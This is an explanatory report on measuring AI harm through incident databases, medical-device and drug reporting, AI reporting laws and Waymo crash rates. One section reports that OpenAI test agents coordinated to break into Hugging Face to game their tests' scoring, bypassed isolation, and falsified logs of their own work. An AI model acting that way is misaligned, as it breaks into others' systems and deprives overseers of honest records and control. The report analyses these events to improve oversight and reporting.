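*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares incidents with use by combining AIID's counts with companies' own disclosures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned, and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. The paper argues that some of these figures overstate incidents, because a company that spends more on detection bans more accounts, so the true decline would be steeper. But it also suggests that growing underreporting in AIID may be a much larger bias in the opposite direction. If journalists lose interest in ordinary AI failures, recorded incidents will fall relative to use even if the systems don't improve.

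Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate the rate at which chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support for it. No source counts the conversations in which users seek this support, so the researchers estimated the number of weekly chatbot users in the US and multiplied it by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

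The researchers then used OpenAI's published results on how its models handled difficult conversations about self-harm to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates gave an estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by a little over 40%.

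However, incident reports play almost no part in this result. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying conversations by the failure rate, so dividing harm by conversations just gives the failure rate again, 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The decline comes from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, which the researchers applied to every chatbot in the country. If those evaluations are sound, the conclusion may well be correct for ChatGPT. The databases provided only a minimum, far below the estimates in the millions. The minimum from AIID was 2 cases in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 figure came from two entries about the problem in general, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

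ChatGPT's figures may not apply to other products. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who are the victims in most of the well-known suicide cases. An average dominated by ChatGPT could hide an increase in harm on Character.AI.

Dividing incidents by a company's total users can make a falling incident rate look like a rising one. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 2 million of them use its voice assistant, and the press reports 10 incidents involving the assistant. A year later the company has 120 million users, 8 million of them use the assistant, and the press reports 30 incidents. Incidents per million company users have risen from 0.1 to 0.25, but incidents per million assistant users have fallen from 5 to 3.75. The second rate is better, though it would still mislead if people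 had started using the assistant for riskier tasks.

For fraud, the right denominator is the number of people the fraudsters targeted. User numbers of any kind are a poor choice because the victim of a cloned voice may never have used the software. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't estimate how many people were targeted in deepfake scams and declined to classify the trend.

### Uses that need no total

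The databases are much more useful for learning what can go wrong, because a single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, however many other cases are missing. This was AIID's original purpose. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* presents it as a way for developers to avoid repeating failures, and cites aviation's accident records and a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as inspirations.

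For example, AIID has a 2026 entry on a support chatbot at Meta that reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts. Even without knowing how often this happens, a bank can test whether someone can persuade its own assistant to change a customer's login details. Two other entries describe delivery robots from two companies that reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart in March 2026. The first robot had failed to detect the glass, so any company with a similar robot has a good reason to test it on glass walls.

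Entries can also help separate a general weakness from one product's fault. The batch from May to July 2026 includes court filings with false quotations or citations reportedly produced by ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Westlaw CoCounsel, a specialist legal tool. A law firm could reasonably conclude that it would still need to check citations if it bought a specialist product, but not that the three tools are equally unreliable, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each. The firm should also read the sources behind each entry, because some describe a court's findings and others only an accusation.

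AIID's maintainers largely agree with its critics about the limits of its counts. Atherton and McGregor write that the database is "weakest when treated as a complete statistical census", and warn against using counts to compare the safety of systems without a defensible denominator. The OECD is more ambitious about AIM. It calls AIM an automated monitor of "media discourse", but expects it to reveal patterns of risk over time and inform policy. Others already use incident data to report trends. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists *Time* magazine and the *2026 World Disasters Report* among the publications that have used its classifications of AIID incidents.

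The critics mostly want fuller and more consistent entries, which would make comparisons of causes more reliable. But volunteers and news-monitoring software can't supply a system's version number or logs if the company hasn't published them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that developers and deployers can collect this information about their own systems, but outsiders can analyze it only if companies have to report it.

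## Incident reports required by law

Companies that build AI systems know about failures that the press never covers, and a law can require them to report these to a regulator. US medical device makers have had to report failures for decades, and the requirement covers the hundreds of devices that now use AI. Laws written specifically for AI companies are much newer, and the first official summary of reports under California's law isn't due until January 2027. Medicine therefore offers far more evidence of what mandatory reporting achieves.

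### What the duty covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. Individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains.

A medical device manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or 5 if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Because the rule covers malfunctions, the reports include near misses, whereas a bank's loss database omits near misses that cost nothing.

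The manufacturer can only report what it knows, however. To show the effect of this, the earlier identity for reports needs one more term:

reports = uses × harm rate × share noticed × share of those told to the company × share the company passes on

Suppose a device harms 1,000 patients and, as with the bank's assistant, 30 of the cases reach the manufacturer. If the manufacturer would voluntarily report half of them, the regulator gets 15 reports. If the law requires it to report all 30 and it fully complies, the capture rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%, but the other 970 cases still go unreported. A hospital's own duty to report may help, but only if someone at the hospital has noticed the harm.

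Noticing an error may be the hardest part of reporting it when software reads scans or test results. A patient whose tumor the software misses goes home with a clean result, and the hospital may learn of the mistake only if the patient comes back. Babic and colleagues describe a report about a patient who received a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain and a CT scan, which gave doctors a reason to look at the earlier result again. If a patient with the same result had moved to another city, the first hospital might never have heard about the later problems.

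### Reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They found 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275), accounted for 63% of the total.

The researchers also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories have 82%. The reports are concentrated by either figure, but this doesn't show that the two products are especially dangerous, because Babic and colleagues had no data on how often each device was used. They suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

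Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices and found 489 reports, which involved 36 of the devices (about 5%). The other 655 may be safe, seldom used, or wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

The two studies' totals differ partly because reports that concern AI are hard to find. Device codes don't identify AI, so *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* screened reports by hand after automated language tools proved too inaccurate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* instead matched reports by manufacturer and device name. A regulator counting these reports would therefore have to choose a search method first.

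Many reports also lack basic facts. In Babic and colleagues' sample, all the reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. Without a date, nobody can measure the reporting lag. Location matters particularly for AI, because a device that developers trained on one hospital's patients may perform much worse on another's.

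Manufacturers are legally required to report, but they can't always supply the missing facts because customers don't have to answer their questions. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that the user had never replied.

A report can mislead even when all its fields are complete. Both deaths in the sample were reported in calls from relatives of people who had used the glucose monitor. According to a later clarification, one death had nothing to do with the device. In the other case, the user had many health problems and nothing linked the death to the monitor. Someone who counted deaths without reading the descriptions would have included both, though the reports gave no good reason to blame the device for either. Most reports on the microbe instrument, by contrast, concern misidentifications, which can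 be life-threatening, but the reports often don't show how serious the mistake was.

The categories suit hardware better than AI. The international coding system has 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of them for software. Suppose a hospital's patients are older on average than when the developer trained its model, and the model now misses 8% of tumors instead of 5%. The software still runs as designed, and each missed tumor looks like the sort of mistake the hospital already expected, so nobody has an obvious malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues argue that this sort of drift, along with bias against particular groups, doesn't fit well under the FDA's idea of a malfunction.

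### How many drug reactions go unreported

Drug safety research gives a better idea of how large the reporting gap can be. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the harmful drug reactions researchers had detected with those that had been reported. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

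The median capture rate is 6%, and the middle half of the rates runs from 2% to 18%, so even within that range the same number of reports could represent nine times as many reactions in one place as in another. Despite decades of experience with drug reports, there is evidently no single multiplier that a regulator could apply to all of them.

Serious harms are reported somewhat more often, but still not reliably. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs found a median underreporting rate of 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. The two groups of patients aren't strictly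 comparable, but a reporting rate taken from one place could clearly be wrong by a factor of ten or more in another.

These figures come largely from voluntary reporting by doctors and other health workers, so they don't measure how well a legal duty to report works. They are more relevant to the earlier step, in which someone must notice a harm and tell the company. Applying them to AI devices involves a good deal of guesswork, but they show how little one can infer from an absence of reports. A device expected to produce three reports has about a 5% chance of producing none. If 6% of harms are reported, three expected reports correspond to 50 harmed patients, so a device with no reports could plausibly have harmed dozens of people.

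### Comparing reports without a denominator

Drug regulators have long had to work without knowing how many people took a drug or what share of reactions anyone reported. One of their methods is to compare the mix of reports about one product with the mix about all the others. The result is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that concern the problem of interest, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same two counts for all other products.

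Suppose 20 of 100 reports on one scan-reading device concern missed findings, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports on all other devices. The shares are 20% and 5%, so the ratio is 4. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 6.4, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely at ratios of 2 or more based on at least a few reports.

The method's main advantage is that some unknowns cancel. If this device has three times as many users as expected, or its users are three times as likely to report every kind of problem, its 20 and 100 become 60 and 300, and the ratio stays at 4. The ratio would change if users became more likely to report missed findings in particular, for instance after a newspaper story about them.

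Unfortunately, the device's overall risk also cancels out of the ratio. If the device became twice as dangerous in every respect, it would have 40 reports of missed findings out of 200, and the ratio would still be 4. Suppose instead that hospitals had used the device for a million scans and all the other devices combined for another million. The device would then have 20 reports of missed findings per million scans and the others 50, so its reported rate would be lower despite its ratio of 4. An improvement can even raise the ratio. If the manufacturer fixed a fault that caused 40 of the device's 80 other reports, missed findings would make up 20 of the remaining 60, and the ratio would rise to 6.7.

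In Babic and colleagues' counts, injuries make up 42 of the glucose monitor's 275 reports and 42 of the 668 reports on all the other AI devices. The monitor's share is 2.4 times as high, enough to attract attention under the rule of thumb. But 319 of those 668 reports concern the microbe instrument, which has only 3 recorded injuries. Without it, the comparison group has 39 injuries in 349 reports, and the monitor's ratio falls to 1.4. Whether the monitor stands out therefore depends heavily on the hundreds of malfunction reports sent in by one manufacturer of laboratory equipment.

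A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports behind it, but it doesn't establish how often the device fails. A bank could use the ratio the same way for its assistant. If pensions account for 12% of complaints about a new version, up from 4% under the old one, the bank should read the pension conversations, even though it can't tell from the ratio whether wrong answers about pensions have become more common.

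### Reporting duties for AI companies

The main AI laws differ in who must report incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for judging people's creditworthiness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

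| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for some widespread or infrastructure incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
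| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Official summary | None required by the article | Anonymized, yearly from January 2027 | Anonymized, yearly from January 2028 |

The EU originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for credit scoring would then start in December 2027 at the latest. The RAISE Act's duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both US laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

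If the hypothetical bank's assistant misstated a fee, neither US law would require the bank to report it, because companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The bank's loan model could fall under the European rules, but an assistant that answers questions about card fees probably wouldn't. Most of the everyday errors discussed so far fall outside these laws and are left to the operator's own records.

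They also leave out most near misses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

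Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm in response to opponents' concerns. The FDA, by contrast, does not limit reports to actual harm, and 91% of the 943 reports in Babic and colleagues' sample were of malfunctions. At most 86 would have remained under a rule that required death or injury.

California also requires very little information in each report. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the number of times the developer ran the model, so even a full set of reports wouldn't be enough to calculate an incident rate. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summary goes to the legislature and the governor.

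The deadlines shorten only part of the reporting lag. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The banks in the operational-loss data took an average of 251 days to discover a loss, and a deadline of this kind would not shorten that delay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

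In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own.

Later that month, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents had possibly deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke such behavior. They thought the hardest requirement to establish was a materially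 higher catastrophic risk. On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law covers it, even though reports are meant to bring such information to light. The Hugging Face case supports their objection. In July, they noted that public accounts didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The answer became public on August 26, more than 15 days after OpenAI's announcement, when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had done extensive research on falsifying the records of their own work. The finding considerably strengthens the argument for deception,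 but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, companies could anonymize most of these reports and send them periodically. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A narrower duty has some merit, because a broad one can also bring in hundreds of malfunction reports with important facts missing, as MAUDE shows. But catastrophes on the scale in SB 53 are hopefully so rare that a yearly count of them would be almost useless for judging whether AI was becoming safer.

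Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the state lowers the threshold, it will need to count the old and new categories separately to keep its yearly totals comparable.

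### What an investigation adds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack could count as one incident, as 700, or as none if only incidents that SB 53 required OpenAI to report are counted.

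OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the decisions of the 700 that attacked were far from independent. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 whose tasks came from the coordinator directly or through others. If the agents hadn't found a way to communicate, the number of attackers might have been close to zero. The count alone doesn't show this, and a company that treated it as a 2% or 3% chance of misbehavior per agent would badly misjudge the next test.

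The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to pass anyway. If the agents had been trying to steal the answers, storing the answers more securely might have seemed enough. METR's account gives OpenAI more reason to look for broken tasks and to study what its models do when they can't succeed honestly.

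METR also found that agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Some AI agents can evidently alter the logs that investigators would use to judge them, so a company needs at least one record that its agents can't access.

OpenAI also restricted METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. Mission Local notes that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts.

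METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission have to worry about whether companies will invite them in future. A legal right of access would remove much of that worry, but SB 53 doesn't require outside audits.

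METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Without a log, a company would have to choose cases from the incidents that happened to be discovered. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its servers, but if an agent escapes its controls inside a company's own network, nobody outside the company may notice. A fine for failing to report the escape is a weak deterrent if nobody else is likely to find out.

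The number of these hidden cases is now part of a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, had notified the affected organizations, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

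Even if the figure of 80 is right, it is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how many tests it ran. Most of these cases also might not appear in California's official figures, because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable in its own right only if it causes death or injury. The state's first yearly summary could therefore list no critical safety incidents, even though the state's attorney general is in court over more than 80 alleged losses of control at one company.

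## Vehicle crashes and insurance claims per mile

Driverless taxis come much closer to the loan model than a bank's assistant does. Their operators know how many miles the cars have driven, people mostly agree on what a crash is, and police forces have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Some of the evidence, such as whether an airbag went off, is like a loan payment in that it doesn't depend on a person noticing anything. The companies don't have to publish a forecast of their crashes, but the human crash rate can take its place. If the cars are safer than human drivers, they should crash less often over the same distance.

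### The federal crash reports

Most of the US evidence comes from crash reports required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. Manufacturers and operators must report crashes that involve automated driving systems, which need no human driver, and some crashes that involve "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. Companies must report serious crashes within five days of learning about them, and NHTSA collects monthly reports of other crashes involving automated driving systems.

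This duty covers far more than California's SB 53 does. In 41% of the crashes reported by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. (That figure leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.)

NHTSA amended the order on April 24, 2025, effective June 16. The amendment kept the basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A fall in reports of minor crashes after June 16 may therefore be unrelated to safety. The new form also dropped the ZIP code of the crash, but NHTSA restored it in September. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that companies can still keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed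 for, and the written description of the crash.

The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA warns that companies filed some crashes under the wrong type of system and is working with them to correct the records. Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that few companies publish their mileage. Companies also fill in the form differently. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, but Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only "None" would find 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's, and might conclude that Cruise had almost no crashes.

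Because mileage is missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, much as drug regulators compare the mix of reports about a product. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them from behind. These comparisons include every company that files reports, but they can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

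*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, although it had data on only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Waymo's good results are therefore weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars.

### Waymo's crash rates

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes in the federal reports with a human benchmark based on state records of mileage and police-reported crashes. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Per mile, Waymo had 96% fewer of these with an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer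 with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

The company's website now covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
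| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Given chance variation in a count of 183, the reduction could be from about 79% to 85%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes (88) were rear-end collisions, compared with a human benchmark of 169. Only 15 were at intersections, where the benchmark was 404.

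For serious injuries and deaths, the rates imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anything from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's totals for December 2025 also imply 3 such crashes, so the company seems to have had no more in the next 100 million miles. Some could still be missing, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

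These figures pool every version of the software that Waymo has used. The company explains that splitting up the miles would make the results less certain. In the four cities in both sets of figures, Waymo had about 54 injury crashes in the 92 million miles it added in the first half of 2026, or 0.59 per million miles, down from 0.71 before. The newer software may well be better, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so 92 million miles are too few to tell reliably whether an update has made the cars a sixth safer.

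### Choosing the human benchmark

Using the wrong unit can greatly distort a comparison of crash rates. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to figures on Waymo's website, US drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. If its cars had 1.3 crashes per million miles, that would be 61% fewer than 3.3, but using 1.9 by mistake would give 32%.

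The benchmark also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 5. A fleet with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles is then 70% below the human rate for the same streets, but only 50% below the city average.

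Waymo makes this adjustment by weighting the human rates by how much it drives in each area. Its benchmark therefore changes over time, unlike a forecast that a bank records in advance. The benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco fell from 7.47 to 6.71 per million miles between the December and June figures, perhaps because Waymo was driving more in quieter areas. The method doesn't adjust for the time of day because the state mileage data are yearly averages.

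Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which no one touched the Waymo car, such as when it brakes suddenly and two other cars collide. Police records wouldn't list a human driver's untouched car either, so this treats both sides alike. But if robotaxis caused more of these crashes than people do, the comparison wouldn't show it.

### Crashes the police never hear about

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo's sensors detect even slight contact and federal law requires the company to report injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain 68% of these crashes, the adjustment divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%.

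Without the adjustment for underreporting, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment therefore affects the result more than chance variation does, but Waymo's injury crash rate would still be much lower than the human rate if the police recorded every human injury crash. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those reductions are, if anything, probably slightly understated.

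This choice affects comparisons of minor crashes much more. Waymo's website gives two figures for the share of human property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Suppose police record 4 minor crashes per million miles among human drivers, and a driverless fleet has 11. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, the true human rate is 10, and the fleet's rate is slightly higher. If 69.7% go unreported, the human rate is about 13.2, and the fleet's rate is 17% lower.

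In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. When they included every crash with property damage, the reduction was statistically significant in three comparisons but not in three others, and they urged caution about those results.

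### The insurers' institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made the two sets of crashes comparable without estimating how many human crashes were missing. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

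The institute has some ties to Waymo. The company supplied the robotaxi mileage data, and its website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But the researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024 (Smart Cities Dive), so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The two rates would be equal if Waymo had about 203 crashes. IIHS classed 21.6% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, while Jang, who used a language model to make similar judgments, classed 26.8% of a comparable set that way. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would be about 61% lower than the human rate.

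The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles in each of two cities, but police record 5 of them in one and 2.5 in the other. A robotaxi with 1.6 reportable crashes per million miles would appear 68% better than human drivers in the first city but 36% better in the second, even though it performs equally well in both.

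The method also relies on descriptions written by the operators, which can omit the most important fact. Of 112 crashes in which another field of the form recorded an airbag deployment, Jang's language model classed 20 as too minor to report to the police. None of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the description in only 7. A company can therefore file a report on time and tick the airbag box, yet still give anyone who reads only the description the wrong idea of the crash. If the institute's researchers missed some crashes in this way, their figure of 64 is too low.

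Teoh and colleagues don't think their method is sustainable, because someone has to read the description of every crash and the number of crashes keeps growing. IIHS also concluded that the federal system is inadequate for tracking a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

Replacing judgment with a fixed rule, such as counting any crash after which a vehicle needed towing, doesn't necessarily help. Towing is a sensible sign of damage for human drivers, but robotaxi companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which a truck towed only the automated car and 159 in which it towed the other vehicle. Counting all tows as a sign of severity made backing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of driverless crashes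 as of human ones, but no backing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

### Empty cars and average drivers

In about half of driverless crashes, the robotaxi has no passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so a comparison of injuries favors it even if it drives no better than a human. Among the crashes that Jang compared, 66% of human-driven crashes involved an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the 38-point gap between human-driven and driverless crashes. This adjustment is imperfect because trips with passengers may use different roads at different times from trips without them.

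Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. This reply is fairly strong, because airbag deployments fell by 82%, as much as injuries did, and empty seats can't explain that. The empty cars aren't a problem for someone interested only in the total number of people hurt, since a car with nobody inside puts fewer people at risk.

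The average human driver is easier to beat than a sober, attentive one in a new car. Waymo says it uses the average because it wants to measure its effect on current roads, and because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The average is a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride home in one would want a stricter comparison, which the available data can't provide.

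The results also apply only to the places where Waymo has driven. Analysts have pointed to its reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison, and its cities get little snow.

### Insurance claims

Waymo also works with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims from third parties, such as the owner of a car that a robotaxi hit. Unlike the benchmark from police records, this comparison doesn't depend on whether an officer wrote a report.

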